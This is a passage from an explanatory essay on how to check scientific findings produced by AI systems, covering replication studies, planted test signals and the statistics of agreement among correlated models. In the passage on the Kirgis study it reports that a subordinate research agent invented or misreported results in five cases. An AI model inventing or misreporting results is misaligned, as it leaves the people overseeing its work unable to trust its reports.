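Researchers have since used language models for more of the planning. Coscientist, described in 2023, used language models to design chemistry experiments and run them with automated equipment. A debate among agents, as in Google's co-scientist, can identify the hypothesis that a language model rates most plausible, whereas Adam's procedure identified the experiment most likely to show which hypothesis was wrong.

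A system that proposes a theory and picks its rivals can make the theory look good by choosing weak rivals. Outside scientists can prevent this by adding their own rival theories, including the best existing one, and by setting the rule for choosing experiments before the system runs its search.

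## Replicating the result and replicating the discovery

Even a well-chosen crucial experiment misleads if its result is wrong, so scientists repeat experiments. When a machine produced the theory, "replication" can mean several things. Suppose the alloy model predicts that a new alloy will crack at 400 megapascals, and a laboratory confirms it. Someone could cast and break the alloy again, reanalyse the laboratory's readings, or run the model again. Or another team could look for a theory of cracking from scratch, using its own system and alloys.

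### Four things to repeat

| What people repeat | What they change | Errors this can expose | Errors this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement | Sample, instrument, operator | A bad sample, a faulty gauge, an invented reading | A correct prediction made for the wrong reason |
| The data analysis | Analyst or code | Bugs, results that hang on one arbitrary choice | Faults in the data |
| The machine's run | Random numbers, wording of the prompt | Answers that came up by luck in a single run | Mistakes the system makes every time |
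| The whole discovery | Team, system and data | Faults peculiar to the first team, system or dataset | Faults that both discoveries share |

Rerunning the machine takes the least effort of any check and is the easiest to overrate. A network with frozen weights is a fixed calculation, so the same input gives the same output, including any systematic error. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its answers vary, but averaging them reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose each run overestimates the alloy's strength by 50 megapascals on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 20. Averaging 100 runs cuts that standard deviation to 2, but the result is still about 50 megapascals too high.

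People who can read a theory know which conditions a repeat experiment must match. The Hall-Petch relation includes grain size but not the metal's supplier, so a second laboratory has to match the grain size but can buy the metal anywhere. Users of an opaque model don't know which conditions its success depends on, so if a repeat fails, they can't tell whether the model is wrong or the second laboratory changed something that mattered. They can find out by changing the supplier, furnace and testing machine one at a time, but that takes many more experiments.

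### Ripasudil and two analyses of the same cells

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system of language-model agents called Robin. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe asking it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows debris (phagocytosis). Robin searched the literature, suggested drugs that might make these cells swallow more, and outlined a test. People then gave the drugs to cells, added beads that glow once swallowed, and measured the glow. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the team tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

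Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent. A scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both had to decide which particles passing the detector were single living cells and which were debris, clumps or dead cells. The scientist also subtracted background glow, but there was so little that subtracting it is unlikely to explain the gap. Without the scientist's analysis, readers of the preprint would have had only the larger figure. The version that Nature published in May 2026 gives 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

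Finch's conclusions can vary between runs, so Robin can start ten separate analyses of the same data and look for a consensus. This exposes a run that differs from the others, but ten runs of the same agent with the same prompt may all misjudge the same particles. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy in choosing hypotheses, because a judge that always preferred the longer hypothesis would make the same choice every time. The language model that ranked Robin's hypotheses made the same choice 88% of the time when it saw the same pair twice, while human experts did so 61% of the time.

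A better analysis can't make up for the limits of the experiment. The cells came from one commercially available line. Robin had suggested feeding them fragments of light-sensitive cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the team used beads because they were available. The team also gave ripasudil at five times the concentration of the earlier candidate, Y-27632, so the higher dose may partly explain ripasudil's better result. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposures.

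An update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) says that the Nature paper includes validation in primary human cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-cultivated line. That addresses one of the weaknesses, although the developers at FutureHouse again reported the result. They told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that ripasudil needs further validation before anyone can consider it a viable treatment.

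### Liver scarring in organoids

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of Google's co-scientist at Stanford University, reported in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. They asked it how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in such changes: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, one of the scientists chose two other targets from the literature.

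The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue that they grew from human stem cells and treated with TGFβ, a growth factor that causes scarring. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented scarring without harming the cells, and so did three drugs that block BRD4. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic. The drugs against the scientist's two targets didn't work either.

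The score of two out of three against none out of two sounds impressive, but the sample is five targets. If all five had been equally promising and two were going to work, the chance that both would be among the machine's three is

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = \frac{3}{10}$$

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that co-scientist chooses targets better than people do.

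The evidence that the drugs work in organoids is much stronger. The team imaged 16,333 organoids across the study. For the main measurements of vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs, it used at least three batches, with more than 30 organoids for each treatment. The number of batches matters more than the number of organoids, because organoids in one batch share preparation and handling. Counts of collagen-producing cells, based on at least ten batches, agreed with the images.

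The paper's most quoted figure, a 91% reduction with vorinostat, refers to changes in DNA accessibility rather than scarring. TGFβ had caused such changes around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of changes by 91%, as measured in three batches. The BRD4 drug in the same test reduced the number by only 43%, yet it also prevented scarring, so the size of this effect does not directly indicate how much a drug benefits the liver.

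Repeating the experiment in more organoids would not show whether results in organoids reliably predict results in patients. Organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Results in organoids also differ from those of at least some animal experiments. Drugs that block EZH2, one of the scientist's two targets, had reduced scarring in two mouse models but did nothing in the organoids. Vorinostat had also reduced scarring in rodents, which makes it more likely that the drug works but less surprising that a machine with access to the literature proposed it.

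Twelve of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. None of the twelve is credited with generating the experimental data, so, unlike FutureHouse's staff, the people who did the laboratory work were not testing a system they had built. But they were still working with the developers, so neither study is a replication by an unconnected laboratory. For an independent replication, outside scientists would need to buy the drugs, grow cells from other donors and measure the effects without knowing which samples had received which drug.

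### When a machine confirms its own predictions

In November 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Computers had predicted the compounds, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. Software then identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays, which depends on how their atoms are arranged.

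Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis unreliable and argued that many of the products were probably known materials in which different elements share the same sites in the crystal. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own sites. The A-Lab's team accepted that people could analyse the data more carefully, but defended its achievement in automated synthesis.

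If the critics were right, running the robots again would have produced the same powders and the same mistaken identifications. Chemists could challenge the result without making new samples by repeating the analysis with different assumptions. King lists the risk that AI scientists will "automate error" among the risks of building them. Laboratories can reduce that risk by having people use a different method to check a random selection of automated confirmations, including apparently clear ones.

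### KOSMOS and the random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, reanalysed three hypotheses about the effects of radiation on cells or tumours. The hypotheses came from KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes explanations. They were readable, but Nusrat and Nusrat judged them by their performance, because a language model can write an equally persuasive explanation for a pattern that arose by chance.

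They compared each hypothesis with a null model, which shows what results to expect if there is nothing special about the genes that KOSMOS chose. To build one, they replaced those genes with randomly chosen ones, repeated the calculation thousands of times and counted how often the random genes did at least as well:

$$p = \frac{\text{random choices that do at least as well}}{\text{all random choices}}$$

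One hypothesis was that the activity of a cell's DNA-repair genes is related to how strongly the cell responds to radiation through p53, a protein that helps to control damaged cells. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the activity of five repair genes in four cell lines and found a rank correlation of −0.40 with the p53 response. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% correlated with the response at least as strongly, whether positively or negatively, so Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false.

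"Unsupported" would be more accurate, because the test was too small to support the hypothesis even if it was true. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders. Eighteen of these (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction, which is almost exactly the share that the random genes produced. Two give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect correlation would occur by chance about 8% of the time and miss the usual 5% threshold.

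Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict how strongly breast cancer cells responded. Across 16 cell lines, OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response, and 34% of random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as the one well-supported discovery.

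That verdict depends on how KOSMOS found CDO1. If 0.39% of genes do as well, that is about 80 of the roughly 20,000 in the human genome. A program that searched the whole genome for strong correlations would be certain to find some. If KOSMOS picked CDO1 mainly because of what biologists already knew about it, the correlation is more impressive. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as KOSMOS, so they repeated the analysis but not the discovery. The obvious next step is to measure CDO1 in cell lines outside that dataset.

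The remaining hypothesis was a signature, a set of genes whose combined activity is supposed to predict a patient's outcome. KOSMOS proposed 12 genes to predict relapse after treatment for prostate cancer. Among 248 patients, a one-unit increase in the genes' average activity was associated with a relapse rate 2.46 times as high. An ordinary significance test gave $p = 0.007$, so an association this strong would be rare if the signature were unrelated to relapse. But 37% of 5,000 random signatures had an effect at least as large.

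Nusrat and Nusrat also found that the signature correctly ranked 61.3% of patient pairs by time to relapse, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random signatures did as well. They called the overall result uncertain. The ranking is probably the fairer measure, because the 2.46 depends on the scale. If a random signature's average hardly varies between patients, a one-unit increase is an enormous change, so the signature can appear to have a large effect while predicting very little.

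### Why almost any genes can predict cancer

The ordinary test compares a signature with genes that have no connection to relapse, which are hard to find in some cancers. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tried three signatures unrelated to cancer on data from 295 breast cancer patients. One came from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival, and the results were statistically significant by ordinary tests.

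Venet and colleagues then tried random signatures, and 77% of them passed at the 5% level. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most $1/0.77$, or about 1.3, in favour of a meaningful signature. The ratio could have been as high as 20 if only 5% of meaningless signatures had passed, as the significance level implies. Of 47 signatures that researchers had published, 28 were not significantly better than random ones of the same size.

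The cause was cell division. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of the genes in the data rose or fell with a measure of how fast cells were dividing, so almost any large group of genes contains some information about growth. Reading the list of genes and removing every one known to be involved in cell division did not solve the problem, because the signatures still reflected growth. Adjusting statistically for the growth measure worked much better and eliminated most of the signatures' predictive power.

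Testing signatures on other patients does not necessarily expose this error. The published signatures ranked almost identically in a second group of patients, because growth matters in that group too. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that a signature with no biological basis would fail in independent groups. It reports that signatures tuned by a computer to one group of patients, until they appeared to multiply the risk more than twentyfold, were useless in other groups.

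The two findings are compatible. Testing on new patients reveals when a signature only fits chance patterns in one dataset, but it may not reveal when a signature named for something else is measuring growth. Even detecting chance patterns may require several new groups of patients. In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, researchers tested more than five million random signatures and found 1,138 that predicted outcomes in three separate groups of patients, but none of these predicted outcomes in a fourth group.

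### Hiding a known answer

Testers can find out how often a discovery process succeeds by hiding answers in the data and counting how many it recovers. The physicists who ran LIGO, two detectors in the United States built to find gravitational waves, tried this on themselves. In September 2010, a few of them secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal from two dense objects spiralling into each other. Their colleagues found the signal, estimated that noise would produce one like it less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. In March 2011, the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

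The secrecy meant the exercise tested people's judgement as well as their software. When the detectors picked up a strong signal in September 2015, one of the physicists' first questions was whether someone had planted it. Nobody had, and the signal became the first direct detection of gravitational waves.

Testers also need datasets that contain no law. Suppose a system finds the right law in 90% of datasets that contain one, but also reports a law in 30% of datasets that contain only noise. A reported law then has a likelihood ratio of $0.9/0.3 = 3$. If only one in ten real datasets contains a law that the system could find, the probability that a reported law is real is 25%. Reducing false reports to 3% would raise it to 77%, a much larger gain than finding every hidden law would bring. Nusrat and Nusrat's random genes served a similar purpose by showing how often a meaningless choice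 looks like a discovery.

Asking a language model to rediscover a famous law is a poor test, because the model may reproduce the law from its training data. Testers can invent a law instead. For example, they could simulate a solar system in which gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The exponent the model reports would then show whether it learned from the simulated data or repeated Newton's law from its training.

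A high score on invented laws predicts success on unknown ones only if both are hard to find for the same reasons. Invented laws tend to be short formulas, and the testers usually supply all the quantities that appear in them. In a real problem, the crucial quantity may be one nobody has measured, as with hydrogen in the alloy. The instruments may also have faults that no simulation includes. LIGO's planted signal was a good guide to real ones because physicists could predict from general relativity what to expect, and because they planted it in the real detectors, with all their noise.

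For uninspectable theories the problem is worse, since testers can plant only formulas they can write down. If a network's strength is finding patterns too complicated for anyone to state, planted formulas won't measure it. Testers can still make the formulas gradually more complicated and see how quickly the success rate falls. If the rate falls from 95% to 40% as the formula grows from three terms to six, they have little reason to trust the system's claims about a pattern with hundreds of terms.

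### Questions that scientists have answered but not published

An unpublished study is closer to a real unknown than an invented law is, because nobody designed the study as a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

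The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error. Anyone could have repeated the analyses exactly and got the same answers, but those answers were inadequate, and the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

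The reviewers thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on distribution shift rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". If the agent had planted a detectable signal in its data and missed it, that would have shown that its experiments were too weak to rule anything out.

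Kirgis and colleagues repeated this project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software to run it. The new agent improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with a real distribution shift, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The repeat makes it less likely that the first failure was due to one model or a software fault.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases could affect a close decision, but they probably didn't affect the decisions on these papers. Automated reviewers that hadn't developed their own answers raised many of the same objections, and both papers exceeded the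 conference's page limit.

The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so we can't tell whether it detected their faults or would have rejected any paper. The rejections therefore don't show that machines can already judge research better than they can do it. Testing the reviewer would require good papers too, just as testing a discovery system requires data with nothing hidden in them.

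Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and an agent's failure to answer a question is not evidence against the answer people found. To count as a replication, a machine's rediscovery would have to reach the same finding from different data, without access to the original. Even then, the agreement would be weaker evidence if the two discoveries shared a source of error.

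## Agreement among separately trained models

Suppose a second team trains its own model of cracking in alloys, and the second model also predicts that the new alloy will crack at 400 megapascals. The models may agree because both are right or because both learned the same mistake. People may be tempted to count the match as a confirmation anyway, because comparing two predictions takes seconds and needs no laboratory. Nobody can read the models to look for a shared assumption, so checkers have to rely on what they know about how the teams built them and how often the models have been wrong together.

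### Levins's argument and its weak premise

Population biologists faced a similar problem with theories they could read. Their models all simplify nature, so a result from any one model may come from its simplifications. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. He called a result that all the models shared a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In his example, three models with different mathematics all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

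In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments, experiments and other ways of finding things out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several models that differ in their assumptions or methods give the same answer.
2. If the answer were wrong, the models would be unlikely to agree on it unless they shared a source of error.
3. They do not share a source of error.
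4. The answer is therefore probably right.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, and Wimsatt described a case in which it failed. Many mathematical models gave the same result, that group selection (natural selection between groups rather than individuals) is a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade, whose experiments with flour beetles had shown a strong effect, reviewed these models in 1978. Because he could read them, he was able to find that they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak.

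Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's argument in 1993. If scientists know that one of the models is true, anything that all the models imply must be true. But if every model is false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, Orzack and Sober saw no clear reason to treat agreement as evidence. It may reflect something the models share rather than something about the world. Levins replied that his models shared a core of assumptions that biologists had good reason to accept and differed in the doubtful ones. He concluded that their agreement showed the result did not depend on the doubtful assumptions.

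A trained network can be useful without being true as a whole. If 70% of its answers are right, each answer is some evidence, like the testimony of a fallible witness, and this removes part of Orzack and Sober's objection. But Levins's reply doesn't work for networks, because nobody can divide one into a well-supported core and doubtful additions, so checkers need evidence about the errors.

### The value of five agreeing models

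Suppose five models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and all five predict that an alloy will crack. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69$$

If the five models are copies of one model, four of them add no evidence and the likelihood ratio is $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$. If the initial probability that the alloy will crack is 5%, agreement among five independent models would raise it to 78%, but agreement among five copies would raise it to only 11%.

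Most groups of models fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe error correlation, the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same questions, by a number $r$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always err together. If every pair of models has the same $r$, then $n$ models count as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At $r = 0.35$, five models count as about 2.1 and a hundred count as 2.8. The limit for any number of models is $1/r$, or about 2.9, so no number of such models counts as three.

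*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from how much the average vote varies. It assumes that every model has the same accuracy $p$ and that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the average vote is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

For $m$ independent models, the variance of the average would be $p(1-p)/m$, and setting the two variances equal gives $m = n_{\text{eff}}$. Because the formula only matches variances, it does not give the probability that a unanimous group is right, which depends on how the models share their errors.

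Two patterns with the same $r$ of 0.35 show the difference. In the first, some questions are harder than others for all five models, and the chance of a right answer varies from question to question according to a beta distribution. In the second, all five models give the same answer to 35% of the questions, as copies would, and answer the rest independently.

| How the five models share errors | Likelihood ratio if all agree | Probability, starting from 5% |
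|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 69 | 78% |
| Some questions are hard for all of them | 6.3 | 25% |
| They act as copies on 35% of questions | 3.3 | 15% |
| They are copies | 2.3 | 11% |

Even a modest correlation thus removes most of the value of unanimity.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by different people for the same task and take a majority vote, in the hope that the programs will not fail at the same time. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

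Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many inputs as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. A later analysis with Susan Brilliant found that some of the joint failures came from unrelated mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

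The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared no code and could not have copied one another's bugs, but some of their errors still coincided. Separate development therefore does not guarantee independent errors, because the problem itself can make errors coincide. A majority vote among the programs could still improve reliability, but by less than its supporters had calculated. Knight and Leveson could also read the programs and find the faults, which checkers can't do with neural networks.

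### Shared errors among language models

Language models have much more in common than those programs did, because their developers use similar methods and overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of over 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

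Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. Developers' names are therefore a poor guide to how independent models are.

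The 60% is not a value of $r$, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Random choice is also an unrealistic baseline, since people who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting. A tempting answer would still mislead anyone who relied on agreement, whether the models learned the mistake from the same text or made it separately. Shared mistakes also limit how useful one model is for checking another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the method overrated models less accurate than the one used for marking, because it counted the wrong answers they shared with that model as correct.

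*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $r$ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. A calculation that did not assume equal correlations gave nearly the same number. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote did no better than the best single model on this dataset and did worse on two others.

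Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each agreed with the reference choice 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Errors were about as strongly correlated across models from different companies as across three models from Google.

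Wrong reference choices could explain part of that correlation. Suppose that 4% of the reference choices are wrong, and that two models each make real mistakes on 4% of the questions, independently of each other. Both models will appear 92% accurate. But when the reference is wrong, both will usually be right and be marked wrong, so their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference choices at random hardly changed their results, but they report this check for a group of much weaker models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

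A faulty answer key can make models appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 models in its sample were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed. A strong consensus against an established answer is therefore a reason to check that answer as well as the models.

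The same problem arises when models predict quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 models' rough numerical estimates. With each model's errors averaged over repeated runs, two models' errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60–0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family. If alloy models behaved this way, when one overestimated an alloy's strength, the others usually would too, and averaging their predictions would leave most of the error.

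### Agreement on random strings

*Consensus is Not Verification*, by Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), tested whether polling models improves their answers to questions that no program can check. They took 25 answers from each of five models to questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Combining the answers by majority vote, by stated confidence or by more elaborate rules gave no consistent gain over a single answer. On the questions about future events, every rule performed at chance.

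The results don't rule out a moderate gain. Three sets had 100 questions each and the expert set had 35, so the margins of error were wide. In one case, a majority vote of a single model's answers was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for its individual answers. The expert questions were also unusually bad for polling, because the makers of that exam had discarded questions that leading models could already answer. This may be why the models scored far below the 50% expected from coin flips.

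In a control experiment with no right answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 random 32-character strings and had each model choose A, B, C or D after reading one. The models' choices should have been unrelated, but several pairs agreed more often than chance. The most similar pair scored 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Because that score measures matching choices in a single pair, it can't be used as the average error correlation in the formula.

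Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share biases beyond their shared knowledge. The control can't show whether these biases come from similar architectures, habits learned from the same text, or something else. Checkers mainly need to know that models can agree even when there is no fact to agree about.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness in most cases. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people in a graduate course had collected the answers by asking the same model each question 50 times. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the most common answer was more likely to be right when the 50 answers agreed more, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

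Agreement among a model's own answers was least informative for GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed most. On a graduate-level science test with four options per question, at least 80% of its answers were the same in 77% of cases, and the common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was more informative for smaller models whose answers varied more, and on a mathematics competition where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. Ding also found that some of the agreement depended on an option's position in the list. Reordering the options often changed a smaller model's majority answer.

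Repeated answers from one model mainly show which answer that model prefers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences could explain. A hypothetical model that drew each answer independently, with fixed preferences for each question, would produce 81–93% of the observed agreement on the science test and 59–78% on the mathematics competition.

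Agreement among different models can identify correct answers better than agreement among one model's repeated attempts. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems separately, then used their agreement to choose among twelve solutions by one of them. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, this method chose the right answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the most common answer among the twelve. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

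Liu's explanation concerns wrong answers that attract several models. If $s$ is the probability that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer, the probability that all $M$ models agree on that answer is

$$s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ models err})$$

With four models, $s^M$ is about 0.13 if $s = 0.6$ and 0.0001 if $s = 0.1$. When a problem has many possible answers, models that make different mistakes rarely agree by accident. In Liu's tests, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of 500 mathematics problems, 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of a set of questions with up to ten options.

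This helps to reconcile Liu's results with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who used only yes-or-no questions and considered them the most favourable case for polling. In one respect such questions are the least favourable case, because any two models that get one wrong must give the same answer. So if two teams' alloy models predict the same precise strength, that is better evidence than if both predict that the alloy will crack, provided the models don't share a bias that pushes their strength predictions in the same direction.

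*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the later conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, suggests that agreement may be a useful warning that a question needs extra checking. This goes too far as a general rule, because in Ding's data agreement was always evidence for an answer, though sometimes only weak evidence.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Language models mostly learn from what people have written, so their agreement may reflect human opinion. Scientific models that learn from molecules or materials might agree because they have all learned something about matter. To look for such agreement, researchers compare the lists of numbers that different networks use to represent the same molecules. These lists may differ in length and scale, but researchers can check whether molecules with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in another.

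Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the representations of 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some models took in molecules as strings of text, some as the positions of atoms in space, and others took in proteins. Their representations were often similar, even between text models and atomic models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues think this suggests that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

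The similarity between text models and atomic models is the best evidence for that view, because their inputs are so different. But the small molecules in this comparison varied little in shape beyond what their chemical structure dictates, so the text and the atomic positions contained much the same information. The models could agree because both group molecules with similar atoms and bonds, without having learned any physics that would help predict something new.

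Shared training data are another explanation for the agreement. On materials like those in their training data, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture but different training data. Many of the atomic models were also trained on energies calculated with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, and Edamadaka and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy against such calculations. If the approximation gets a material's energy wrong, the models that reproduce it best will agree on the wrong energy, and only laboratory measurements could reveal the error.

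The models behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the atomic models had been trained on crystals and similar materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues tested them on larger, more complex molecules. Nearly all performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same limited information and missed the same important features. Models with the same architecture now resembled one another more than models with the same training data did.

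This is a serious problem for the argument from agreement, because the models had the same gaps in what they had learned about unfamiliar cases. People most want a second opinion on those cases, since they have few measurements to compare the predictions with. The result also depends on how one measures similarity. The models' overall arrangements of the unfamiliar molecules were more alike than their arrangements of familiar materials, but they matched less closely on which molecules were nearest neighbours.

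### Galaxies in images and spectra

Astronomers can compare networks on objects whose properties they already know. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, tested eleven families of networks on galaxies with known masses, distances and rates of star formation. Most of the networks had learned from everyday photographs or text and had seen few galaxies, if any. For each galaxy, the study found its $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in two sets of representations, $N_k(z_1)$ and $N_k(z_2)$, and calculated the share that appeared in both:

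$$\frac{|N_k(z_1) \cap N_k(z_2)|}{k}$$

Networks whose representations contained more information about the galaxies' physical properties also agreed more with other networks about which galaxies were close neighbours in those representations. A measure of similarity in overall arrangement showed no relationship with the amount of information. This fits the result for unfamiliar molecules, where the overall arrangements were similar but the predictions were bad. Agreement about close neighbours may therefore be a better sign of knowledge than similarity in overall arrangement.

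Borrell and colleagues also compared representations of images with those of spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. No network was trained on both. Image networks that captured more of the galaxies' physics still matched the spectrum network more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar. This trend was much shallower than the one between images from two telescopes, but it is harder to explain by shared data or methods. In a test with pairs of image networks, removing the parts of the representations that corresponded to mass, distance and star formation made the two networks' representations less similar, while removing random parts did not.

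The DINOv3 family of networks was an exception. Its smaller networks had learned by imitating a larger one, their teacher. Larger students generally had representations closer to the teacher's and further from those of the other families, although they captured the galaxies' physics at least as well. Borrell and colleagues caution that these networks also differed from the others in ways besides having a teacher. Even so, two students of the same teacher may agree because they imitate the same network, so their agreement should not count as independent evidence.

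The two studies suggest that scientific models are similar partly because they describe the same world and partly because they share sources. The evidence for the first cause is strongest where different instruments recorded the same objects and people could compare the results with known properties. Neither study measured how often the models' predictions were wrong together, which a checker needs to know to use their agreement.

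### Building independent models

People who want to test the alloy model by agreement can try to make a second model independent of it from the start. They can do this without understanding either model, but they need the cooperation of both teams:

1. Use disjoint data. The teams train on different alloys from different laboratories. Splitting one laboratory's records in half would not be enough, because a badly calibrated gauge would affect both halves.
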